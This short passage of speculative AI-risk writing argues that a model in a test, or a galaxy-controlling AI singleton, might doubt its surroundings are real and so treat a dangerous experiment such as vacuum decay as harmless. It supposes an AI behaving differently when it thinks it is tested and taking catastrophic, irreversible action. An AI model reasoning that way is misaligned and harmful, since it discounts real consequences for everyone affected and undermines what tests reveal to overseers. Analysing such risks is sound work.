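A model in a test may also have good reason to doubt that its surroundings are real. Similar doubts could make an AI less careful about vacuum decay, because the prospect of destruction restrains an agent only if it thinks the destruction would be real. A singleton in control of a galaxy would have far better evidence about its surroundings than a model in a short test, but it might still give some weight to the possibility that it was in a simulation, especially if it had been trained in simulated worlds. If it cared only about the real world and thought its surroundings were probably simulated, it might treat a dangerous experiment as harmless.
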